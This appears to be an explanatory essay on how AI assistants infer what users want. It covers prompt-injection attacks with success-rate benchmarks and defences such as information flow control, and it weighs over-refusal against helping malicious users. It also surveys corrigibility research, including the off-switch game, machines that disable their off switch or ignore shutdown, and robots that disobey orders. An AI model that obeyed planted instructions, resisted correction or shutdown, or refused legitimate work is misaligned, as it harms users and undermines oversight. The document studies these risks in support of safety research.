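The assistant also should not treat a suspicious line as evidence that the user wants the opposite. An outsider who learned that it did this could get the files deleted by planting a line in favour of archiving them.

An assistant that mistook the planted line for the user's own words would reach 90% confidence, below the 96.5% required for deletion in the earlier folder example. But if it counted a second planted line as independent evidence, it would reach 99.4% and delete the files.

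Language models receive the user's request and the contents of a document as one sequence of tokens, and have to work out which words carry the user's authority. Attackers exploit this by writing text that claims to have that authority. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces text from an email used in a 2025 attack on ChatGPT. The email mixed ordinary office tasks with a claim that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, but an email can't grant that authorisation unless the user has given the sender the authority to do so.

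### How often injections succeed

Early agents were easy to mislead. In InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 was vulnerable 24–47% of the time, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a more recent public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. A model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

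Participants could see the full conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so the competition may overstate the risk in that respect. But it counted an attack only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack also met a standard for concealment.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

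| Model | Anthropic's figures | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Anthropic's figures appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and OpenAI's appear in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The companies report different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because they used different sets of attacks or different versions of the model, so 2.0% and 8.5% aren't directly comparable. Still, Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's figures, while Astra's is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's, which suggests that Opus 5 is harder to mislead on this benchmark.

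The type of task and the safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that when Opus 4.8 worked as a browser agent, attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. It also reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, and safeguards lowered that rate only to 57.1%.

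The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injection attacks succeeded against Opus 5 browser agents across 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 2%. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, and a developer who builds a different agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

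Newer models aren't always better at resisting injection. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, although safeguards closed the gap in practice. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI also tests its models with automated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time when sent directly through chat and 3.77% when the agent read them in outside content. For Astra, the rate for outside content fell to 0.21%. But OpenAI trains its models with a similar automated attacker, so Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

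OpenAI also measured how often agents engage with an outsider's text and how often they obey it. The researchers gave agents a browsing task and left a simulated message board where they would find it, with posts urging them to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often agents would do these things in ordinary use.

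The low rates on these benchmarks may not hold for longer, more complicated work. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor claims that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider in realistic business tasks. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the risk is serious, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

### Tracking sources and checking actions

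If a statement's source determines how much it should count, an obvious defence is to record the source. Microsoft's FIDES does this with *information flow control*, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In general, this technique labels each piece of data by origin and carries the label over to anything derived from it. A fixed rule outside the language model can then block a deletion if the decision to delete depended on text from an outsider. At least for that action, the outsider's text counts as no evidence of what the user wants (a likelihood ratio of 1), however persuasive it is.

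Users often want an assistant to act on outside text. Someone who asks it to make the changes listed in their accountant's email has delegated some of their authority to the accountant. The assistant can't do what the user asked if it ignores the email, so it needs to know what the user delegated and to whom. Labels also record the channel through which text arrived, which doesn't always show who wrote it. An attacker may have taken over the accountant's email account, or the user may have pasted a stranger's text into their own message.

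Another approach is to train an agent to check, before it acts, whether the action serves the user's request. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a method for this called PIPETTE, from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The agent doesn't need to recognise an attack. If the user asked for a summary of their emails, sending a payment doesn't serve that request, no matter who suggested it.

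Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models with this training. The researchers then picked 40 tasks where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected model. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of these tasks. One model finished 65% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 62% before the training, so the training didn't make the agent less useful.

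A filter that throws out suspicious documents can stop more attacks, but it also removes information the agent needs. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent with PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16% of the time.

The same researchers found that training on more attacks can produce a worse defence. They trained one version of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another on 4,282 from a different tool. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the first version and 11 of 40 against the second. That difference could be chance, but the pattern appeared in three of four comparisons. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so thousands of examples taught the model little about new ones.

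Checking against the request works less well if the request is vague. Deleting files is a plausible way to "clear out" a folder, so a planted line favouring deletion would pass the check. In such cases, the assistant needs to ask the user.

OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to stop for the user's approval. The tests used simulated workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources made mistakes likely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy lowered the overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Agents probably notice more easily that a purchase needs approval than that a message they were going to send anyway contains a private detail.

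### Changing the stated confidence

An attacker can also change the confidence that an assistant reports without changing its interpretation of what the user wants. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user wants archiving, and it checks with the user when its reported confidence is below 85%. If an attacker makes it report 90%, it archives without asking. If the attacker makes it report 40% on every request, it asks about everything, and users may start to approve its suggestions without reading them.

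*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that two kinds of attack can seriously distort the confidence that language models state in their answers. One alters the text a model receives, and the other uses jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's training. Most of the defences the researchers tried either didn't help or made things worse. They only tested confidence in answers, so confidence about a user's intention may not be as easy to change.

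Models can also overstate their confidence when there is no attacker, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports for Claude Opus 5. A designer could guard against planted text by having the model estimate its confidence from the user's own messages before it opens anything else, but this estimate would miss useful evidence in the files.

### Are uncertain agents easier to nudge?

A website can influence an agent without giving it instructions. A *nudge* is a way of presenting options that steers the choice, such as preselecting one or mentioning that most customers chose it. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) contrasts nudges with prompt injections. Nudges are a routine part of interface design, so an agent will encounter them in ordinary tasks even if nobody is attacking it.

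In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) asked language models to choose from a table of options with several attributes. They then added a default option, a suggestion, or highlighting. The models were much more susceptible to these nudges than people were. Reasoning step by step changed what the models chose, and examples of human choices made them behave more like people, but neither removed the sensitivity. Nudges designed using a model of human decision-making did lead some language models to make better choices.

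Whether an agent should follow a default depends on who set it and why. A delivery option that a shop preselects because most customers want it is weak evidence of what this customer wants. If the shop instead preselects whichever option earns it the most profit for every customer, the default is no evidence of what this one wants, and neither is a line that someone else planted in a file the agent reads.

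In theory, agents should be easier to sway when they are uncertain what the user wants. Suppose an agent assumes that any option is three times as likely to be the default if the user wants it. If the agent was 50% confident that the user wants an option, seeing it as the default raises that to 75%, which may settle the choice. If the agent was only 5% confident, its confidence rises to just 14%, and it still chooses something else.

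This assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. A language model that tends to accept preselected options might do so even when it has good evidence that the user wants something different. Whether models do this seems to be an open question, but researchers could test it by recording a model's confidence in each choice and checking whether nudges mostly change the choices it was least confident in.

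### When users misstate their purpose

The user may mislead the assistant. Someone who wants to break into a company's computers can claim to be testing its security, and someone who really is testing it would make the same claim. Both can type it equally easily, so it is very weak evidence of which one the assistant is talking to.

An assistant that tries to detect harmful purposes can refuse honest users or help malicious ones by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious requests and 2% of honest ones. In 100,000 requests, it flags 95 malicious ones and 1,998 honest ones, so more than 95% of the requests the assistant refuses are honest. The assistant also helps with the five malicious requests that the detector misses.

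Making a model more suspicious mostly trades one error, helping with malicious requests, for another, refusing legitimate ones. Making it less suspicious does the reverse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model helped most often, of those compared, with security tasks that were benign or had both good and bad uses, but it also refused malicious requests least often. On coding tasks related to security, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. To reduce both errors, a model has to get better at telling the two kinds of request apart, which OpenAI claims to have achieved with Astra.

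For its most capable models, Anthropic adds classifiers that look for requests on risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that they activated in under 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions on average. Wrongful blocks therefore occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but this figure doesn't show what share of the blocks were wrongful. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its cautious classifiers will block some benign requests.

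Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably unnecessary.

These classifiers block tasks such as generating exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) no matter who asks, so they don't have to guess the user's motive. A less capable model answers instead, so an honest user who is blocked loses less than they would from a refusal. Organisations that need the full capability can apply for it through a verification programme. Verification is better evidence than a stated purpose because it is harder to fake.

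There is a more general argument for judging the likely effects of an answer instead of the person's motive. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is malicious, $B$ the benefit of the answer to an honest user, and $H$ the extra harm a malicious user could do with it, beyond what they could do anyway. The expected value of answering is

$$(1-p)B - pH.$$

The table takes $B$ as 1.

| Extra harm from a malicious user | Value if 0.1% are malicious | Value if 1% are malicious |
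|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 100,000 | −99 | −999 |

The assistant should answer in the top row and refuse in the bottom one, even if its estimate of $p$ is wrong by a factor of ten. The decision depends on how suspicious it is only in the middle row. The assistant can also estimate $H$ by examining its own draft, whereas to estimate $p$ it has to rely on someone who may be lying. It may be able to leave out the dangerous part of the draft and keep most of the benefit.

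On difficult requests, OpenAI evaluates its models mainly on whether their responses and actions comply with its safety policies, so a model can do well without correctly guessing why the user asked.

But an answer's effects sometimes depend on who receives it. Ordinary medical information that is useful to most people may be dangerous to someone who has been talking about wanting to hurt themselves. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention can become clear only from the conversation as a whole. An assistant that ignored the user's purpose would miss these cases. Assistants can give signs of harmful intent much more weight than a user's assurance that they mean well, because people with harmful plans have an obvious reason to claim good intentions, while well-meaning people rarely have a reason to pretend to be dangerous.

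## Does uncertainty about human goals keep a system open to correction?

A user who sees the file assistant about to make a mistake can stop it only if the assistant lets them. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people modify it or switch it off. A system that is sure of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then no longer achieve the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that uncertainty about what people want can give a system a reason to allow it. If the system aims to serve a person, their reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want.

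The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. A machine can take an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the machine has only a belief about it. The machine can act without asking, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also *defer* by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

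A person who judges perfectly allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so the outcome is worth $\max(U, 0)$. Compared with the best the machine could do alone, deferring therefore gains

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

This gain is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0. The gain is positive if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. It is the same quantity as the value of a perfect answer in the folder example, with the person's decision as the answer.

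The argument works only if the person's decision is related to $U$. If the switch went off at random, as it might in a lightning storm, the machine would learn nothing from it and would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

### When the person can be wrong

Suppose the file assistant plans to merge two project folders. This is worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if they don't. There is really a 70% chance that they want it, and they judge such plans correctly 90% of the time. The two options are worth:

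- **Acting:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **Deferring:** 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7

Now suppose the assistant wrongly believes there is a 98% chance that the user wants the merger. It values acting at 9.4 and deferring at 8.8, so it goes ahead. The user gets an average of 1 instead of 5.7, a loss of 4.7.

The assistant judges that not deferring is the helpful choice because it expects the user to block a good plan 9.8% of the time and a bad one only 1.8% of the time. If it thought the user's judgement was perfect, it would value deferring at 9.8 and would defer despite being overconfident. So overconfidence stops the assistant from deferring here only because it also accounts for the user's mistakes.

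| How often the person judges correctly | Range of beliefs in which deferring is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anything short of certainty |
| 99% | 2.0% to 99.5% |
| 90% | 18% to 94.7% |
| 70% | 46% to 82% |
| 50% | None |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a machine can also underestimate people. Suppose the assistant correctly believes there is an 80% chance the user wants the merger, but thinks the user judges correctly only 60% of the time when the true figure is 90%. It will then act, which is worth 4, when deferring would have been worth 6.8.

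For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², and a person who follows the Boltzmann model, the paper derives the gain from deferring. With β defined as it is here, so that higher values mean a more reliable person, the gain is

$$\beta\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and $C$ is the event that they overrule what the machine would have done alone. The first term is what the machine gains because the person's decision depends on $U$. The second term is what it would lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

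Asking must also have little downside. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed the main results require human feedback to carry no penalty. In the folder example, if an interruption lowers the payoff by 1, an assistant that is more than 95% confident won't consult even a perfect judge.

In this example, too much doubt does much less harm than too little. An assistant that estimates 70% when the true figure is 98% will defer and get 8.8 instead of 9.4. However, in numerical examples, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and that excess doubt did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from.

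A calibrated assistant will not necessarily let people correct it. Suppose two perfectly calibrated assistants each handle many such plans. The first gives every plan a 70% chance of being wanted, so it always defers, for an average value of 5.7. The second can tell that half the plans have a 98% chance of being wanted and the rest have a 42% chance. It carries out the likelier plans without asking and defers on the others, for an average value of 6.0. Its users are better off, but they have lost the chance to stop half of its plans.

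Calibration makes an assistant defer when the person's judgement is worth having, provided the rest of its model is right. It isn't strictly necessary for deference, since an underconfident assistant also defers, and does so more than it should. An assistant that gets better at telling good plans from bad ones will defer less.

### Learning first and deciding later

A machine that defers to people because they know something it doesn't could instead learn what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

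In the folder example, suppose the assistant could disable its off switch, watch the user until it judged plans correctly 99% of the time, and then decide for itself. This would be worth 6.9, compared with 5.7 for deferring. A machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the off switch is the only source of information about the person's goal in their game, and that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then act.

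If a machine really is learning what people want, it may be good for them that it stops accepting correction once it is certain. The danger is that it learns the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People seem to have some influence over the AI while it is uncertain about the colour, but once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it no longer needs them.

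A designer might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn anything more. *updated deference* argues that this would also remove the machine's reason to defer. The machine defers because what people do depends on what they value, and that same dependence lets it learn by watching them. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could resolve, the machine will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, much as if it had a fixed goal.

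A machine that only watches a person can easily remain uncertain about their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an observed action is also among the best for another goal, it can raise belief in the true goal only up to a limit. Suppose archiving a file is the only good action for one goal, while archiving and compressing it are equally good for another. If the machine starts at 50/50, seeing a perfectly rational user archive the file raises the probability of the first goal to only 67%.

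Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replied to MIRI's argument in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that a machine that starts with a broad prior and can still learn will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Continuing to observe is itself an action the machine can propose, and unless it is certain that people would allow this, it does best to let them decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, people have no reason to object. Russell also argued that the machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out everything better. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a goal that achieved 99.9% of the same value, people would probably still do far better with the machine than without it.

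Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that a machine stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people know how to write will have settled on something far from what they value. If someone did find a perfect rule, the machine wouldn't need correcting, but that is different from allowing correction.

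Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Earlier examples suggest that it could. For instance, the system watching someone walk to C, a destination missing from its list, became almost certain that they wanted A. Russell is formally right that this requires a prior that gives the truth zero probability, but a designer can create one just by leaving a possibility off the list. His point about near misses is good if the omission is small, but nobody has shown that it would be.

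Yudkowsky's argument is also strongest for a very capable machine that can learn in secret and resist people at the same time. Learning without asking is hard for an assistant that needs the user's reply to learn anything about a new plan, but it could still treat that reply as evidence rather than as a command. If the user objects to the merger, an assistant that was 70% confident in it becomes 21% confident and stops. One that was 98% confident is still 84% confident after the objection, values the merger at 5.3, and continues if nothing prevents it.

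*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions two assumptions behind the original result. AI agents might not value learning, and those that do might not learn people's actual preferences. Either problem would weaken a machine's incentive to defer, even before it had learned all it could.

### When the model of human values is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. In its example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine value the risky option at 2 + 52θ.

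The faulty machine takes the risky option whatever θ is, because it values that option at either 2 or 54. In 5% of all cases, the error occurs and θ is 1, so the option's true value is −50. Even if the option were worth the maximum of 2 in every other case, its average value would be −0.6.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty machine values switching off at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more, so it ignores the instruction to switch off. It starts with exactly the right probabilities for θ, the person's hidden parameter, but it is wrong about how θ affects the value of each action. A calibration test that covered only θ would miss this fault.

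Carey then considers a machine whose code forces it to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can now get 0.9 on average by choosing the safe option and shutting down any machine that ignores that choice. But the problem comes back if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for the reward it would have received by continuing is enough if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but not if avoiding the switch brings a slight benefit.

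A machine can sometimes serve a person better by disobeying an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can follow it or do something else. If the robot's model is right, acting on its best inference about what the person wants, based on all the orders so far, is never worse on average than obeying each order, and it is better if the person makes mistakes. The robot can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, it disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

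The result changes if the model is wrong. When the simulated robots' models left out some features that people cared about, the robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the models had extra, irrelevant features, the robots obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. But the larger models in this test always contained the true features. A larger model that still lacks one can make a robot confidently wrong, as happened with Bobu and colleagues' robot arm.

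Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and records how often its model would have led it to obey if each order had been the first. If this happens too rarely, the model is probably wrong, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with missing features did better with this check, and robots without missing features did no worse.

Carey objects that the check relies on other parts of the robot working. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict every order perfectly, pass the check, and then perform the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down. He recommends giving the machine a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify, and ensuring that the machine has no incentive to remove it.

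Each paper seems right about a different situation. A robot with a good model can serve people better by interpreting their orders, but people most need the off switch when the model is bad. A reasonable compromise is to let an assistant question ordinary requests but require it to stop when told to.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants some files deleted and is equally likely to be running version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth, while not running it is worth 0.

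| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 does best to refuse and one with version 2.0 does best to agree, for an average of 1. The assistant can do better by running code for version 1.0 immediately and asking only when the code is for version 2.0. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0, and the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user, even though its only aim is to help them.

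Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, sharing more information can, surprisingly, make the machine defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant asks less when the user is told exactly which one they have. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also make it switch from always deferring to almost never deferring.

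Full communication does restore deference. If the assistant can say which code it has, the user can make the right decision every time, and always asking is worth 2. This is another reason for an assistant to describe its plans precisely, besides helping users notice misreadings.

More information never makes the user and the assistant worse off if both play optimally. But if the user ignores what a question implies about the assistant's private information, giving the user more information can lower the average value. The assistant may then have an incentive to keep the user less informed.

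Garber and colleagues argue that it matters if the assistant sometimes doesn't defer, even when its policy is the one that maximises value to the user, because the payoffs in such a game may leave out part of what people want, including things that would make them want to keep control. Their game has one round, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how often examples like these arise in practice.

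### Correction that doesn't depend on doubt

Calibration helps but can't guarantee deference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result also applies only to a machine that is already trying to do what the person wants. Building such a machine is an unsolved problem. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept changes.

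A person may also have no settled $U$. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one. If the user has never decided what should happen to the old drafts, a machine that treats every hesitation as a clue to a hidden preference could become confident in a preference that doesn't exist.

Other researchers make deference part of the machine's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities to guarantee corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach ranks these utilities in strict order of priority and doesn't require uncertainty about human preferences. A strict ranking prevents what happened with the assistant at 98%, where a large expected benefit outweighed the duty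 to allow shutdown.

Designers can also leave some of a machine's preferences incomplete, so that it doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe machine needs both incomplete preferences and uncertainty about what people want.

These results all concern idealised machines. Astral Codex Ten points out that a system trained the way today's language models are has no obvious place for explicit uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning and not of AI in general, but most current assistants are built on deep learning. The off-switch game doesn't predict whether a language model will stop when its user tells it to. It applies more directly to systems such as CLIPS and REVOIR, which calculate probabilities for a user's possible goals.

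A designer can require either kind of assistant to get approval, and enforce this with software that the assistant can't change. In the folder example, this rule lowers the expected payoff by 0.6 if the assistant's 98% confidence is justified, and raises it by 4.7 if the true chance is 70%. The rule is worth having if users want less than 94.7% of the plans that the assistant is 98% sure about. To check this, the designer needs a record of what users wanted in cases where the assistant had to ask.
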